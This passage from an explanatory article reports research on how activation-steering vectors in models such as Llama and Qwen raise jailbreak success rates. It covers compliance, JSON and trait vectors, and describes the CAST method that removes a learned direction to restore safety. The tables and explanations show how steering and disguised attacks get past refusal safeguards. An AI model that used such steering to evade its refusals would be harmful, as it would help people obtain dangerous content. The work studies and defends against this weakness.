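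In Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench from 2% to 38.5%, without any attack technique. The JSON vector raised that rate from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. When Xiong and colleagues added an automated attack, Llama 2's rate rose from 77% without steering to 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector.

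The requests in both halves are all harmless, so the vector captures the difference between complying and refusing but not when to refuse. Adding it therefore makes the model more compliant with every request.

The JSON result is more surprising because the examples have no obvious connection with refusal. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the vector makes a structured opening more likely and an apology less likely, and that the rest of the answer follows from that opening. The software set the activation's level along this vector to the average for the JSON examples, much as affine editing would. The result is therefore further evidence that controlling the starting level doesn't protect against unwanted content in the vector.

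Adding harmful requests to the contrast set reduced the damage in a preliminary test by Xiong and colleagues. A broader study by Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, suggests that this helps less than it seems to. They tried to reduce unnecessary refusals in four models using five steering methods. Their positive examples included harmful requests with refusals, so that the vector would preserve those refusals. These are the results for vectors made from a simple difference between averages:

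| Model | Harmless questions answered | Safe with harmful requests | Safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering Llama 3.1 8B halved its share of safe responses under attack but barely reduced its safety on ordinary harmful requests, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests might miss the problem. Safety under attack fell for all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points, although the smallest of these falls could be due to chance.

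Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on Qwen's activations. Attacks disguise harmful requests, and the activations for these requests lie close to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless questions then does the same for disguised harmful ones. The harmful examples in the contrast set didn't prevent this because they weren't disguised. Adding known attacks to the set might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new ones.

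### Learning which part to remove

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, proposed a repair that doesn't rely on a known refusal direction. Instead, it searches for the direction whose removal makes the steering vector safest. They call it CAST, for Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering. (An earlier method, Conditional Activation Steering, has the same acronym.)

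The language model itself stays unchanged. Starting from a random direction, the software repeats these steps:

1. It removes the part of the steering vector that lies along the current direction and stretches the rest back to the original length.
2. On harmful requests, some of them inside attack templates, it measures how much less likely refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" are with the new vector than without steering.
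3. On prompts about the trait, it measures how far the model's predictions with the new vector are from those with the original one.
4. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, it measures whether refusal words have become more likely than without steering.
5. It adjusts the direction to reduce a weighted sum of the three measurements.

The sum is

safety loss + λ₁ × (change in effect − ε) + λ₂ × (increase in false refusals)

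The small number ε is the largest change in the steering effect that the developer will accept. The limit for false refusals is zero. When a measurement exceeds its limit, the software raises the matching weight, λ₁ or λ₂, and lowers it once the measurement is back within the limit. The developer therefore doesn't have to find suitable weights by hand for every vector.

Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows average attack success at a strength of 1 across plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, including three not used in training.

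| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction helped substantially only in Qwen 14B. CAST brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama to within a percentage point of its unsteered rate. It also lowered the worst-case rates. For Llama, the highest rate for any combination of trait and attack was 51.2% with the original vector and 8.3% with CAST.

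On average, the vectors still kept 87.6% of their original effect in Qwen 14B, and in the other two models the effect became slightly stronger. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the false refusal rate was never more than 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered model's.

The two constraints were essential to this result. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, the original version raised attack success by 18.4 points, and CAST raised it by 1.6. Without either constraint, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered rate, mainly because the model refused more requests, and false refusals rose by 50 points.

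### Is the repair only a removal?

Li and Kasneci describe the harmful part of a vector as separable from the useful part. If CAST only removed the harmful part, attack success should return to the unsteered level. In both Qwen models it fell below that level, so the repaired vectors must actively protect the model in some way.

The repaired vectors don't seem to lower attack success simply by adding refusal. A vector that adds refusal at a strength of 1 should remove it at −1, but these vectors lowered attack success at both strengths. For one kind of attack on Qwen 7B, success fell by 11.2 points at 1 and 28.8 points at −1. Since the training used positive and negative strengths together, it may have produced vectors that disrupt the attacks in either direction. The trait formula can't account for that, because it treats refusal as an amount that the vector adds or subtracts.

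In the Qwen models, the original vectors raised attack success mostly at positive strengths, in line with the March audit. In Llama 3.1 8B, they often raised it at both positive and negative strengths. Overlap with a single refusal direction doesn't explain the Llama result.

### Limits of the repair

The software is not guaranteed to find the best direction or to meet the constraints exactly. It must also learn a new direction for each steering vector, which takes 90 minutes to two hours on one high-end graphics processor. A shared direction would save time, so Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits and removed the average from a sycophancy vector for Qwen 7B. This reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7, whereas removing a direction learned for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

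Removing more than one direction didn't clearly help. For Qwen 7B's power-seeking vector, removing two lowered attack success by a further 1.9 points but also reduced the steering effect by more than half.

Some damage also remains at high strengths. Li and Kasneci report that attack success stayed within 5 points of the unsteered rate, but only when averaged over the three traits. At a strength of 1.5, the modified corrigibility vector still raised Llama's attack success rate by 12.5 points on one attack template, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

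Li and Kasneci also use the unsteered model as their standard of safety. For each refusal word, the safety loss is

p × log(p/q)

where p is the word's probability without steering and q its probability with the repaired vector. If steering halves the probability from 80% to 40%, the loss is 0.8 × log 2, or about 0.55. If it halves the probability from 2% to 1%, the loss is only about 0.014. The training therefore puts almost no weight on harmful requests that the unsteered model already answers. Attack success can still fall below the unsteered rate, as it did for both Qwen models, but the method doesn't specifically target harm that was there before steering. To do that, a developer could take the values of p from a safer model, which Li and Kasneci did not try.
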